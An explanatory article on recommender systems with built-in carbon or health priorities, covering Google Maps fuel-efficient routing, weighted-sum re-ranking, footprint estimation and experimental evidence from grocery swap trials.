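# Built-in value priorities and user preferences in recommender systems

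## What does it mean for a recommender to have a built-in value priority?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will choose or like. Online shops, recipe sites, music services and social media feeds depend on recommenders because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. Some providers also give the system a built-in value priority, which is a goal fixed in advance, such as lower carbon emissions or better nutrition. The system then favours items that serve this goal, whatever the individual user prefers.

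Many drivers encounter a built-in value priority in Google Maps. The app recommends routes mainly by travel time, whereas a shop's recommender relies on predicted taste. According to Google's help page, when fuel-efficient routing is on, the app also considers fuel or energy use, along with live traffic, road conditions and the simplicity of the route. It recommends the most efficient route when that route has "roughly the same arrival time as the fastest route". If the greener route takes significantly longer or saves too little fuel, the app shows the relative savings so that the driver can compare. The help page doesn't specify how many minutes count as "roughly the same", so Google decides how much extra time to accept for a given fuel saving. In Popular Science's *How to use less gas when driving with Google Maps*, a 35-minute test trip had an estimated fuel saving of 9 percent for three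 more minutes of driving.

To turn the feature off, a driver taps the profile picture, opens Settings and then Navigation, scrolls to "Route options" and switches off "Prefer fuel-efficient routes". The switch is also in the options menu when directions are on the screen. The app then recommends the fastest route regardless of fuel use, though it still marks the most efficient alternative with a green leaf. The help page does not state whether the switch is on by default. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google Maps to offer eco-friendly routes* (2021), Google announced that the greener of two comparable routes would be the default unless users opted out, and NREL, the US energy laboratory whose expertise Google drew on, described the plan the same way.

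Google estimates in *AI for sustainability* that the feature cut emissions by more than 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. It subtracts the fuel used on the efficient routes that drivers chose from the fuel it predicts they would have used on the fastest route, so the figure depends on an assumption about what those drivers would otherwise have done. Savings on a single trip can be small. *A Holistic Approach for Equity-aware Carbon Reduction of Ridesharing Platforms* (2024) collected Google's route options for 44,794 trips and found that the fuel-efficient one added less than 1 percent to the distance and less than 2.5 percent to the time, but did not always save much fuel. The total is large because drivers make so many trips. In *New Maps updates to help you get around Europe more sustainably*, Maguire counts 500 million a month and puts the 2024 saving at 2.7 million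 tonnes, which is less than half a kilogram a trip.

### From candidate items to a screen

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that many commercial recommenders share, although they differ in detail. The group included academics and staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, and drew on its experience of running large systems.

The process starts with a pool of items that excludes anything the operator has removed for breaking its policies. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search cuts this pool from perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A more precise model then gives each candidate a relevance score, an estimate of how well it fits the user based on the user's history, the item's content and circumstances such as the time of day. Many systems also re-rank the candidates by comparing them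 with one another, for instance so that a single topic or source does not fill the list. Finally, the app displays the list with the pictures, labels and buttons its designers have chosen.

A provider can bring in a fixed priority at any of these points. Suppose a grocery site wants to sell lower-carbon food, and a shopper who often buys beef mince is looking there for dinner ideas. The site could filter the most carbon-intensive products out of the candidates. It could add or subtract points from each product's score for its carbon footprint, and set how much the footprint counts relative to relevance. It could leave the relevance scores alone and change the order afterwards, moving a lentil ragù above the beef one. It could keep the order and label each dish with its footprint. Or it could preselect an option, such as plant-based mince in the recipe's shopping list.

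*Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) re-ranks shopping recommendations by product carbon footprint, the greenhouse gases that analysts attribute to a product, in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) lists several cues, including the traffic-light nutrition labels that researchers have put into recipe recommenders. Google shows emissions estimates for flights and badges for certified hotels. Google Maps considers fuel use when comparing routes, labels the fuel-efficient route with a leaf, and preselects the route it recommends. It does not filter out the fastest route.

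The stage at which a value priority is applied matters because each stage works only on what it receives from the one before. For example, re-ranking cannot lift a low-carbon product that the candidate search missed. A filter acts early and leaves no sign on the screen, while a label affects a choice only if the shopper notices it and cares.

### The goal inside a click-based ranking

Even a recommender with no carbon or health goal reflects its operator's choices as well as what users want. Stray and colleagues write that the core of most recommenders is a prediction of engagement, which they define as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. Clicks, shares and viewing time are examples. Each is a stand-in for something the operator cares about but cannot observe directly, and people inside the company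 decide which stand-ins to use and how much each should count.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified scoring rule for a social media feed. The rule adds the predicted probability of a like, three times that of a comment and ten times that of a share, then subtracts ten times the probability that the post is clickbait. A one-in-ten chance that the user will share a post therefore adds as much to its score as certainty that the user will like it. Somebody had to choose that ratio, because the record of clicks and shares does not determine it.

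A stand-in measure can also be less accurate for some users than for others. Stray and colleagues point out that if older people read more slowly, a measure based on time spent will overstate their satisfaction. Operators have other measures to choose from. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, YouTube surveys viewers about past recommendations, and the Swedish public broadcaster has its editors rate each story for importance and public service value. Companies commonly train models on survey answers to predict how the many users who never saw the survey would have answered. It is less clear why engagement remains so dominant. The young adult social media users who took part in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suspected that engagement suits platforms' incentives better than it reflects users' values,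 but they were judging from outside the companies.

Deliberately adding a value to a recommender takes more work than leaving it to optimize for engagement. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news app whose operator wants readers to see a wider range of political views. The team has to decide what kind of diversity it means. Human raters then judge whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives, engineers train a model on those judgements and build it into the ranking, and the company tests the result on small groups of users. If diversity rises and engagement falls, staff negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. They may also limit how much later product changes can reduce diversity. The example is a composite drawn from their experience, not one company's procedure, but it shows how many people make judgements that affect the final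 ranking.

Every ranking has a goal that somebody chose, whether it is based on clicks or on a built-in value priority, but that does not settle which goals a provider may pursue. The two kinds of ranking differ in how they apply the goal to an item. A click-based ranking relies on a prediction about the particular user, so people with different habits see different items at the top, whereas a carbon priority depends on the item itself, since beef mince has the same footprint whoever is looking at it. In *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024) add a distinction about purpose. A platform that demotes hateful posts because its engagement ranking would otherwise spread them is limiting the harm done by its business goal. A shop that gives priority to sustainable products has made a social benefit part of the recommender's purpose, though it may still want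 to make money.

### What people do, say and endorse

Whether a built-in priority goes against "the user's preferences" depends on what the phrase means. It can refer to what people do, what they say they want, or what they would endorse on reflection. *Compass* (2026), a paper on social media feeds, uses economists' terms for the first two. Clicks, watch time and likes show revealed preferences, and users express stated preferences when asked.

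Even on a large scale, a recommender trained on users' behaviour can learn something real about them that differs from what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them.

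Reflective preference is harder to observe. Brown takes the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished people's desires from their desires about which desires to act on. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it, and someone watching the smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is content or ashamed. Brown imagines a similar case in a feed, where a person skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The system records the same twelve seconds whether the person enjoyed the video and would like more, found it eye-catching but considers such videos a waste of time, hated it, or had looked up because a spouse was talking.

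Some behaviour is evidence of what people endorse. Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily undo. Although they were not paid to do so, 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. This is better evidence than a survey answer, because the participants gave something up. Stray and colleagues mention that survey answers are affected by wording and by the tendency to reply in ways that others will approve of. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference would reduce angry partisan content but might also show people more content that matches what they already believe. Someone could ask for such a feed and regret it on reflection.

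For example, a driver might take the fastest route every morning but tell a pollster that she wants to cut her emissions. If she thought about it, she would accept a three-minute delay on a free evening but not on the way to work. A greener default goes against her habit, agrees with what she told the pollster, and matches her considered view only some of the time.

People can endorse things that are bad for them, so what they endorse may also differ from what makes them better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes the return, in research on recommenders, of an old question in economics about whether a system should serve what users choose or what makes them better off. A provider that favours healthy recipes for the user's sake has in effect chosen to serve what makes users better off, while one that favours low-carbon recipes may not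 be addressing the user's welfare at all.

### Whose good the priority serves, and how it reaches the user

A self-regarding value is a goal the provider pursues for the user's own good, such as the user's health. An other-regarding value is one it pursues for other people or the world, such as lower emissions. Stray and colleagues describe this as a tension between individual and societal values. Their list of values includes environmental sustainability, but they report that it did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms in the literature or in their survey of members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of companies, universities and civil society groups. But their synthesis concentrates on social media, news and streaming. In an online shop or a navigation app, choosing one product or route over another can directly change emissions.

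Many priorities serve both the user's interests and other people's. When Google launched fuel-efficient routing in the United States, its announcement, *3 new ways to navigate more sustainably with Maps*, advertised both lower emissions and savings on petrol. The balance varies by driver. If an employer pays for the fuel, the driver spends the extra minutes but saves no money, so the feature serves almost only other people's interests.

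A default is what users get if they do nothing, and they override it when they change it or switch it off. In Google Maps, a driver can override the recommendation for one trip by tapping the faster route, or change later recommendations as well by turning off the setting. However, Stray and colleagues report that most users leave recommender controls alone because they do not know the controls exist, find them hard to use or see no point in the effort.

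A default is also the standard example of a nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers choices without removing options or changing prices much. The grocery site's label, reordered list and pre-selected mince are all nudges. Its filter is not a nudge because it removes the beef, and a steep surcharge on beef would not be one either. But re-ranking can have nearly the same effect as filtering, since few shoppers will find a product that has been moved to the fortieth page, even though it is still on sale.

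*Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) traces the idea of nudging to libertarian paternalism, the view that an institution may steer people towards better decisions as long as they remain free to choose otherwise. On this view, a nudge is always for the benefit of the person who receives it. A default that favours healthier food can meet this condition. A default that favours lower emissions uses the same technique, but mainly to benefit others. Researchers who write about nudging people towards greener products still use the word "nudge", but they no longer require that it benefit the person being nudged.

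## How is a value turned into a ranking?

A recommender sorts items by numerical score, so a provider that wants to favour low-carbon or healthy products must first give each product a carbon or health score. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies apply such a measure when training the model, deciding which platform changes to launch, or serving each list. The choices made in designing the measure can affect a ranking as much as the weight the provider later gives it.

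### Carbon scores

The standard way to measure a product's carbon footprint is life-cycle assessment, in which an analyst adds up the greenhouse gases from each stage of the product's life. For a laptop, the stages are raw material extraction, manufacturing, distribution, use and disposal. Standards such as ISO 14040 and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol set rules for the calculation but leave some choices open. A manufacturer may report a "cradle-to-gate" footprint, which stops when the laptop leaves the factory and omits the electricity it will use. If the footprint includes use, the analyst has to assume how many years the owner will keep the laptop.

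*The Carbon Catalogue, carbon footprints of 866 commercial products* (Meinrenken, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents one of the few open collections of footprints for named products. Companies calculated the figures themselves and reported them between 2013 and 2017 to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental disclosures. The researchers started with 1,597 entries and removed those that were blank, described services or lacked the detail needed to establish a weight, along with 77 that had unrealistic emissions per kilogram. This left 866 products from 145 companies. According to *Carbon emissions embodied in product value chains*, an earlier paper on the same database, 70 percent of the footprints followed one of three leading standards, but only about 35 percent came with a statement of whether anyone outside the company had audited them.

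A footprint also needs a functional unit, the quantity of product it describes. In the Carbon Catalogue, the unit for a printer is the whole printer over its life, while the unit for one kind of board is 1,000 kilograms. Comparing footprints with different units can give absurd results. Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues (2026), in *Eco-Amazon*, collected official footprints for 159 consumer products, including a footprint of 2,040 kg for a brand of toilet paper, nearly four times that of a Dell monitor. The figure makes sense only if it covers something like a tonne of paper. A shop that applied it to a single pack would rank toilet paper below every laptop.

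The unit used to compare foods' emissions can reverse their ranking, even when every figure is right. If we assume round figures of 2 kg of emissions for a kilogram of tomatoes and 4 kg for a kilogram of dry rice, tomatoes are the lower-carbon choice by weight. But a kilogram of tomatoes supplies about 180 kilocalories and a kilogram of dry rice about 3,600, so the tomatoes account for about 11 kg of emissions per 1,000 kilocalories and the rice for about 1.1 kg. Scoring by weight therefore favours watery foods, while scoring by energy penalises most vegetables, which few people eat for their calories. The better unit depends on what the food would replace in a meal.

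Most shops have no footprint figures for most of their products. Felfernig, Garber and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems*, propose reporting "label coverage", the share of a catalogue with a known sustainability label, because low coverage makes any evaluation less accurate. To fill the gap, Spillo and colleagues asked two large language models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to estimate footprints for 49,902 Amazon products from their descriptions, and checked the estimates against the 159 official figures. On average, o3-mini missed by 7.6 kg for clothing, 48 kg for electronics and 103 kg for home and kitchen goods, with about a fifth of the home and kitchen error coming from the toilet paper.

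Spillo and colleagues argue that a recommender needs the right order of products more than their exact footprints in kilograms, and they report rank correlations as high as 0.96. A rank correlation compares two orderings and normally runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). They rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means unrelated. On the usual scale, o3-mini's result is about 0.93 for electronics, which is excellent, but only about 0.51 for clothing. The models may also have seen some of the official figures in training. For a pair of 501 jeans, o3-mini gave exactly the published figure of 33.40 kg. The researchers consider such prior knowledge an advantage because the aim is a correct estimate, but it doesn't help with the many Amazon products whose makers have never published a footprint.

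### Health scores

Nutrient profiling grades a food by how much it contains of nutrients that people should limit or seek out. *MOPI-HFRS* (Zhang, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a food recommender, uses thresholds from health agencies and food law for 16 nutrients. For example, a food with no more than 0.12 grams of sodium per 100 grams gets the tag "low sodium". The system also tags people, so someone with high blood pressure gets a "low sodium" tag too. A food counts as healthy for a person if it has more tags that match the person's than tags that conflict with them. This allows for cases that a universal grade would get wrong, such as an underweight person for whom low-calorie food is a poor choice. However, thresholds per 100 grams ignore portion size, so a stock cube is held to the same limit as a ready meal even though people eat much less of it.

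The Healthy Eating Index rates a whole diet from 0 to 100 by how closely it follows US dietary guidelines, with components such as whole grains, fruit, sodium and added sugars. A single food has no index value, so *An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a person's recorded diet, adds or substitutes the food, and recalculates the index. The food's ranking score is a weighted sum of the change in the index and the food's fit with the person's profile. An orange therefore scores higher for someone who eats no fruit than for someone who eats plenty. In a simulation that assumed all 2,416 survey respondents followed all the advice, the average index rose by 6.45 points.

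A provider also has to decide which foods to compare. A reduced-fat cheddar might earn an A among cheeses but a D among all foods. Grading within a food group favours swaps that a cheese buyer may well accept, but it can give an A to a food that a nutritionist would limit. Grading across groups favours bigger changes, such as hummus for cheese, but someone who has decided on cheese will see only Ds and Es. The same choice arises with carbon footprints. If an electronics shop compares all its products on one scale, it will rank a mouse above a laptop, even for a customer who needs a laptop.

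### Adding relevance and carbon together

Once each item has both a relevance score and a carbon score, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

s = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × carbon

The system scales relevance and carbon to run from 0 to 1 and sorts items by the score s. The value weight λ sets how much carbon counts. At λ = 0 the order depends on relevance alone, and at λ = 1 on carbon alone.

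Suppose a grocery site is choosing what to show a shopper who often buys beef. Item A is a beef lasagne with relevance 1.0 and carbon 0.9. Item B is a vegetable lasagne with relevance 0.8 and carbon 0.2. Item C is baby porridge, with relevance 0 because the shopper has no baby, and carbon 0.05. If the weight on carbon is λ = 0.3, A scores 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.43, B scores 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.50, and C scores 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 0.05 = −0.015. The site therefore ranks the vegetable lasagne first, the beef lasagne second and the porridge last.

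| λ | A: beef lasagne | B: vegetable lasagne | C: baby porridge | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.015 | B, A, C |
| 0.6 | −0.14 | 0.20 | −0.03 | B, C, A |
| 0.9 | −0.71 | −0.10 | −0.045 | C, B, A |

B overtakes A at λ ≈ 0.22. Its relevance is 0.2 lower and its carbon 0.7 lower, so it ranks above A once a unit of carbon is worth more than about 0.29 units of relevance. This exchange rate is λ divided by 1 − λ, or about 0.43 at λ = 0.3. As λ rises further, items can move up the ranking simply because they are low in carbon. The porridge, which the shopper has no use for, overtakes the beef lasagne at λ ≈ 0.54 and the vegetable lasagne at λ ≈ 0.84.

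The scaling can matter as much as λ. Min–max scaling, the usual method, sets the lowest value in the catalogue to 0 and the highest to 1. If the carbon footprints of a shop's products run from almost nothing to 500 kg, a laptop with a footprint of 250 kg has a carbon score of about 0.5. If the shop then adds one product with a footprint of 5,000 kg, the laptop's score drops to about 0.05, and a λ that used to push it down the list now hardly moves it. A λ that works in one catalogue may therefore have little effect in another, or far too much.

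A weighted sum also can't rank some legitimate compromises first. An item D with relevance 0.3 and carbon 0.15 would be a compromise between B, which is more relevant but has more carbon, and C, which has less carbon but is less relevant. Yet no value of λ puts D first, because whenever carbon counts enough for D to beat B, C already beats both. With thousands of items, other compromises are usually available, but an operator who adjusts only λ can never rank some of them first.

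### Measuring what a new order gains and loses

Researchers usually test a re-ranking on old data. They hide some of the items that each user chose, let the recommender produce lists, and check where the hidden items appear. In NDCG@10, each hidden item in the top ten earns 1 divided by log₂(position + 1), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. The total is divided by the best possible total, so a perfect order scores 1.

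Different environmental measures can rank the same recommendation lists in opposite orders. Felfernig and colleagues define the average footprint of the recommended items and, separately, the share of those items with a green label. For example, a list of nine certified products at 1 kg each and one uncertified product at 100 kg would have a green share of 90 percent and an average footprint of 10.9 kg. A list of ten uncertified products at 5 kg each would have a green share of zero but an average footprint of 5 kg. Both measures describe what the system displays. They also define outcome measures, such as the difference in a household's energy use with and without a recommender, which require data on what people did.

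Researchers can run the re-ranker at many values of λ and plot relevance against carbon. A setting lies on the Pareto frontier if no other setting improves one without worsening the other. The frontier shows operators how much relevance they would lose with each further cut in carbon, and which settings lower relevance without cutting carbon, but they still have to judge how much relevance is worth giving up.

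### Filters, caps and joint training

A hard filter removes every item whose carbon score exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.5, it would remove the beef lasagne and leave the rest in order of relevance. With a limit of 0.1, it would also remove the vegetable lasagne and leave only the porridge. A filter is easy to explain and guarantees that nothing above the limit appears, but with a limit of 0.5 it keeps an item at 0.49 and removes one at 0.51, even though their scores are nearly the same.

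A relevance filter guards against the opposite problem. *LLMGreenRec* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts with 100 candidates, scores each by its similarity to the items in the current shopping session, and passes only the 20 highest-scoring to language models that weigh sustainability. A system like this would normally remove the porridge before its low footprint could raise its rank.

An operator can also cap the loss of relevance and take the largest carbon saving within the cap. If a replacement must keep at least three quarters of the best item's relevance, the vegetable lasagne qualifies and the porridge does not. Similarly, Google Maps recommends the most efficient route only if the arrival time is roughly the same. Staff can discuss a cap in familiar terms such as minutes or percent of ranking quality, whereas few people could say what λ = 0.3 means. However, a cap on the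 average loss over all users can still allow a large loss for a few of them, which a cap on every list would prevent.

These methods all leave the relevance model unchanged, whereas joint training teaches the model several goals at once. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on a US health survey that records people's diets and medical data. Training reduces three error measures, called losses. The first falls when the model ranks foods a person has eaten above foods they haven't, the second when the foods it ranks highly match the person's health tags, and the third when the recommended foods differ from one another. At each step, the algorithm calculates how to change the model to reduce each loss, then looks for a combined change that reduces all three. It aims for a point where no loss can fall further unless another rises.

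Zhang and colleagues chose this method because a weighted sum depends on a subjective view of how much each goal should count. Their algorithm avoids a hand-set weight but still produces one particular compromise, so an operator who would accept lists that match users' preferences less well in exchange for healthier ones has no λ to adjust.

The reported health gain was small. Zhang and colleagues measured it with the H-Score, the percentage of recommended foods that share at least one health tag with the user. When the test was limited to calories and macronutrients, MOPI-HFRS scored 38.1 percent and the best competing model scored 37.6. MOPI-HFRS also matched users' preferences better, with an NDCG@20 of 10.3 percent against 9.5, and recommended a much wider range of foods.

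*MORL-A2C* (Vasantlal, Zolla and Zhang, 2026) later found that these numbers were wrong because of two errors in the evaluation code. The code looked up recommendations in the wrong row of a table. For user 42, it fetched the list for the forty-second test record, which could belong to someone else. It also excluded the wrong set of past foods. Fixing both errors, without changing the model's training, raised NDCG@20 from 10.3 to 23.5 percent and the H-Score from 39.4 to 46.1. *MORL-A2C* did not recalculate the rival systems' results, so it is unclear whether MOPI-HFRS is still ahead of them, or by how much.

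Vasantlal and colleagues then added a re-ranker on top of the jointly trained model. It picks 20 foods one at a time, and in training it receives one point for a food the person is known to eat and half a point for a food that shares a health tag with the person. The half point is again a fixed weight, which the researchers chose after trying eight values. The H-Score rose from 46.1 to 69.6 percent, while NDCG@20 fell 12 percent, from 23.5 to 20.6. With all 16 nutrients, the H-Score rose from 64.9 to 90.5 percent, while NDCG@20 fell 9 percent.

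So the large gain in health scores came from an explicit weight, and joint training alone produced much less. But the H-Score was easy for the re-ranker to raise, because the re-ranker's health reward uses the same test. A food passes if it shares a single tag with the person, even if it conflicts with the person's other needs. Covering more nutrients gives a food more chances to match, which probably explains why every system scores higher with 16 nutrients. The researchers noticed that the re-ranker kept recommending a narrow set of foods. They did not compare it with a simple rule that picks the food with the most matching tags.

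### Carbon cuts on Amazon data

*Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, published in June 2026 by Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal of the University of California, Berkeley, is the most detailed test of the weighted sum for shopping. They applied the weighted sum to 72,000 Amazon products, 24,000 each from Electronics, Home and Kitchen, and Sports and Outdoors. Amazon does not supply carbon footprints for these products, so the researchers estimated them from the 866 products in the Carbon Catalogue.

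The researchers compared three estimators. The first averages the footprints of the five catalogue products whose titles are most similar to the new product's. The second prompts a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a number based on the title alone. The third gives the same model the title and the five similar products with their footprints, and prompts it to reason step by step. To test the estimators, the researchers hid the footprint of one catalogue product at a time and estimated it from the rest. The main comparison leaves out 92 products above 10,000 kg, mostly heavy industrial goods, and three for which a language model gave no usable answer.

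| Estimator | Root mean square error (kg) | Mean error (kg) | Median error (kg) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five similar products | 3,002 | 959 | 123 | 0.73 |
| Language model, title only | 1,713 | 791 | 93 | 0.06 |
| Language model with five similar products | 1,709 | 695 | 59 | 0.52 |

A rank correlation of 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal chose the third estimator because it had the smallest errors in kilograms, but those errors are still large for ordinary shopping. The median error of 59 kg is more than the entire footprint of any garment Spillo and colleagues give as an example, from a T-shirt at 4.5 kg to jeans at 33.4 kg.

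To estimate relevance, the Berkeley researchers trained three standard models on Amazon reviews, treating each review as a sign of interest. BPR learns to score products a user has reviewed above those they haven't. NeuMF learns descriptions of users and products from the reviews and combines them with a neural network. LightGCN uses a graph that links users to the products they reviewed, so people with overlapping histories influence one another's recommendations. Each model picked 100 candidates per user, and the re-ranker chose ten of them at each of 25 values of λ. The researchers then looked for the largest reduction in the average estimated footprint that kept NDCG@10 within 5 percent of its value at λ = 0.

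For BPR and LightGCN, the cut was roughly 70 to 86 percent in all three categories. In Home and Kitchen, it exceeded 80 percent for all three models, and a moderate λ even improved NDCG with NeuMF. In Electronics, a cut of 86.3 percent was possible with BPR, but only 7.6 percent with NeuMF.

Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal offer two explanations for the spread. First, some categories contain more close substitutes, so a lower-carbon product can replace another with little loss of ranking quality. Second, NeuMF tends to score its top-ranked products much higher than the rest, so any reordering soon pushes down a product the user wanted. NeuMF also had the best NDCG in every category before re-ranking. A shop that switched from NeuMF to BPR for its larger carbon cuts would therefore lose some ranking quality even before re-ranking, and the 5 percent limit does not count that loss.

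For BPR and LightGCN, quality stayed nearly flat over most of the range of λ and then collapsed. The researchers tested λ in steps of 0.01 from 0.90 upwards to capture the fall. Scaling probably explains part of the pattern. The estimator could return anything up to 10,000 kg, and if even a few products received very high estimates, most others would have carbon scores close to zero, so a moderate λ would hardly affect them. The researchers acknowledge that min–max scaling is sensitive to outliers and leave other methods for later work.

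### How much of the saving is real?

The chosen estimator ranks products less accurately than the simple average does, with a rank correlation of 0.52 against 0.73. Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal defend the choice by pointing out that the weighted sum uses the size of each footprint as well as the order, but a re-ranker that often gets the order wrong will promote the higher-carbon of two products. They used only the chosen estimator for the re-ranking, so it is unknown how the choice affected the savings.

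The simple average may also do better in the test than it would in a shop. The Carbon Catalogue lists some products more than once because companies reported them in several years. When the researchers hid one entry, another year's entry for nearly the same product could still be among the five neighbours. An unfamiliar Amazon product would rarely have such a close match. These repeated entries would also help the language model when it is given neighbours, but the average depends on the neighbours completely.

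A more serious problem is that the study measures savings with the same estimates that the re-ranker minimises. Suppose two kettles each have a true footprint of 50 kg, but the estimates are 20 kg and 80 kg. If the re-ranker replaces the second with the first, the evaluation records a saving of 60 kg although emissions would be the same. Across a large catalogue, sorting by low estimates systematically favours products whose footprints are underestimated. The true saving is then smaller than the reported one, and the gap grows as the estimates get worse. Part of the 86 percent is probably real, since the estimates bear some relation to the true order, but there is no way to tell from the study how much. A stronger test would re-rank with one set of estimates and measure the result with another that has different errors, or use products with official footprints.

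Even if the carbon footprints were perfectly accurate, a lower average would not necessarily mean greener versions of the same products. The carbon score compares everything in a category on one scale, so the average falls when a cable replaces a monitor, but a shopper who wants a monitor will still buy one. The close-substitutes explanation would be more convincing if the researchers had checked whether the promoted products did the same job as those they displaced.

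The 5 percent limit also restricts the re-ranker less than it appears to. The test hides one product per user, and NDCG@10 depends only on where that product appears in the top ten. If it was missing from the original top ten, the re-ranker could replace all ten products for that user with no measured loss. The measure cannot detect whether the other products became less useful, and the researchers note that it does not fully represent what users get from a list.

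Finally, the study relies on past reviews, which only a minority of buyers write, and nobody saw the re-ranked lists. It therefore cannot show whether people would buy the lower-carbon products, ignore them or shop elsewhere. The savings it reports are reductions in the estimated footprint of the products a shop would display.

### The same method with recipes

In *Towards Carbon Footprint-Aware Recommender Systems for Greener Item Recommendation*, Kalisvaart, Mansoury and colleagues (2025) avoided estimating footprints from product titles by working with recipes, whose ingredients have published emission values. They took about 5,600 recipes from Food.com and multiplied the weight of each ingredient by its emissions per kilogram. Four students looked up weights for measures such as "a handful of cabbage". They left out ingredients in amounts under 50 grams and took most emission values from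 one website. In a check of 100 random ingredients, 92 had a suitable match by name on that website. The check did not test whether the emission values were right.

Because the footprints remained uncertain, Kalisvaart and colleagues converted them to a greenness score from 0 to 5, using a logarithm so that a few very high-carbon recipes would not dominate. This deals with the outlier problem of min–max scaling. But the score applies to the whole recipe, not a portion, so a stew for twelve looks less green than the same stew for four.

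One formula adds the predicted rating and a greenness score, each with its own weight. With weights of 0.6 on the rating and 0.4 on greenness, the greenness of a standard recommendation model's lists rose by 72.6 percent, while its NDCG@20, a measure of ranking accuracy, fell by 2.7 percent. Across all the models and settings, greenness rose by up to 89.1 percent and accuracy fell by at most about 11 percent.

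The two studies measure both the gain and the loss differently, so these figures don't show that the trade-off is better here than on Amazon. The 72.6 percent is a gain on an index that gives more weight to green recipes near the top of a list, not a 72.6 percent cut in emissions. The accuracy measure also had little room to fall. Cooks had given 77 percent of the recipes in the test data five stars, so a random order scored 0.86, against 0.95 for the model before re-ranking. A loss of 2.7 percent is about 0.026 points, which is more than a quarter of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings and the many low-carbon recipes made it easy to improve greenness without hurting accuracy, and that the result may not hold elsewhere.

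The study also tested seven recommendation models that had no carbon goal and learned only from ratings. Their lists were about as green as random ones. A recipe's carbon footprint had little relation to its rating, so cooks seem to have rated recipes without considering emissions. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether they would cook a greener recipe if a site moved it to the top of the list.

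## Do people choose differently when a system favours healthy or low-carbon items?

Researchers test how a built-in priority affects people's choices by changing what people see and recording what they choose. Some have offered shoppers an alternative to a product they had just picked, some have changed the order of products on the page, and others have studied suppliers that preselect the greener option. Most of the food trials used simulated online shops where nobody paid for the groceries, while the largest study of preselection followed electricity customers with real bills.

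### Offering a swap

A swap offer recommends an alternative when a shopper picks a product. Someone who adds a beef burger to the basket might be offered a turkey burger, which they can accept or decline. Grummon, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested such offers on 1,201 US adults in *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint*. They say earlier trials had tested swaps to healthier foods, but none had measured whether lower-carbon swaps reduce the carbon footprint of what people buy.

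The researchers built an online shop with 5,550 products, using the pictures, names and prices from a large grocery chain's website. Each participant shopped there three times, about a week apart, with a budget of $50 for six kinds of food and drink, including meat, dairy and snacks. On the first visit, the shop had no labels or swaps. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 300. On the second and third visits, one group had climate swaps, one had health swaps, one had both and one had neither.

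In the climate group, every product had a grade of A, B, C, D or F, based on how its carbon footprint per kilogram compared with others in the same food group. When a shopper tried to add a product graded C, D or F, the system offered up to eight alternatives graded A or B, with the most closely related first. The health group had nutrition grades and swaps that worked in the same way. The combined group had both grades, and every swap had an A or B on both.

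The last three rows of the table give the change from the first visit to the later ones, relative to the change in the group without swaps.

| | Climate swaps | Health swaps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps offered per visit | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Share of offers accepted | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| Health score (1–100, higher is healthier) | +2.4 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| Carbon footprint (kg per kg of product) | −3.3 | −0.4 (not significant) | −2.8 |
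| Spending | −$2.30 | −$1.70 | −$1.40 |

On the first visit, the chosen products had an average carbon footprint of 8.5 kg per kilogram of product, so climate swaps cut it by about 39 percent and combined swaps by about 33 percent. Climate swaps also made the baskets healthier, whereas health swaps had no clear effect on carbon. Some healthier foods, such as low-fat dairy, have fairly high footprints. Combined swaps did about as well on each measure as the swaps designed for that measure. The effects did not fade between the second and third visits, and Grummon and colleagues found no sign that the effects depended on a shopper's age or concern for health or the environment.

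The 39 percent fall is in the average footprint per kilogram, not the footprint of the whole basket. A small pack of cheese counts as much in this average as a large jug of milk. The researchers also did not match the alternatives to the original products on price, so part of the lower spending may come from swaps that happened to be cheaper.

All three swap groups reported more guilt, shame and worry than the control group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but no more pride or inspiration. Even so, 77 percent of those who answered approved of grocery shops offering climate swaps, and 85 percent approved of health swaps.

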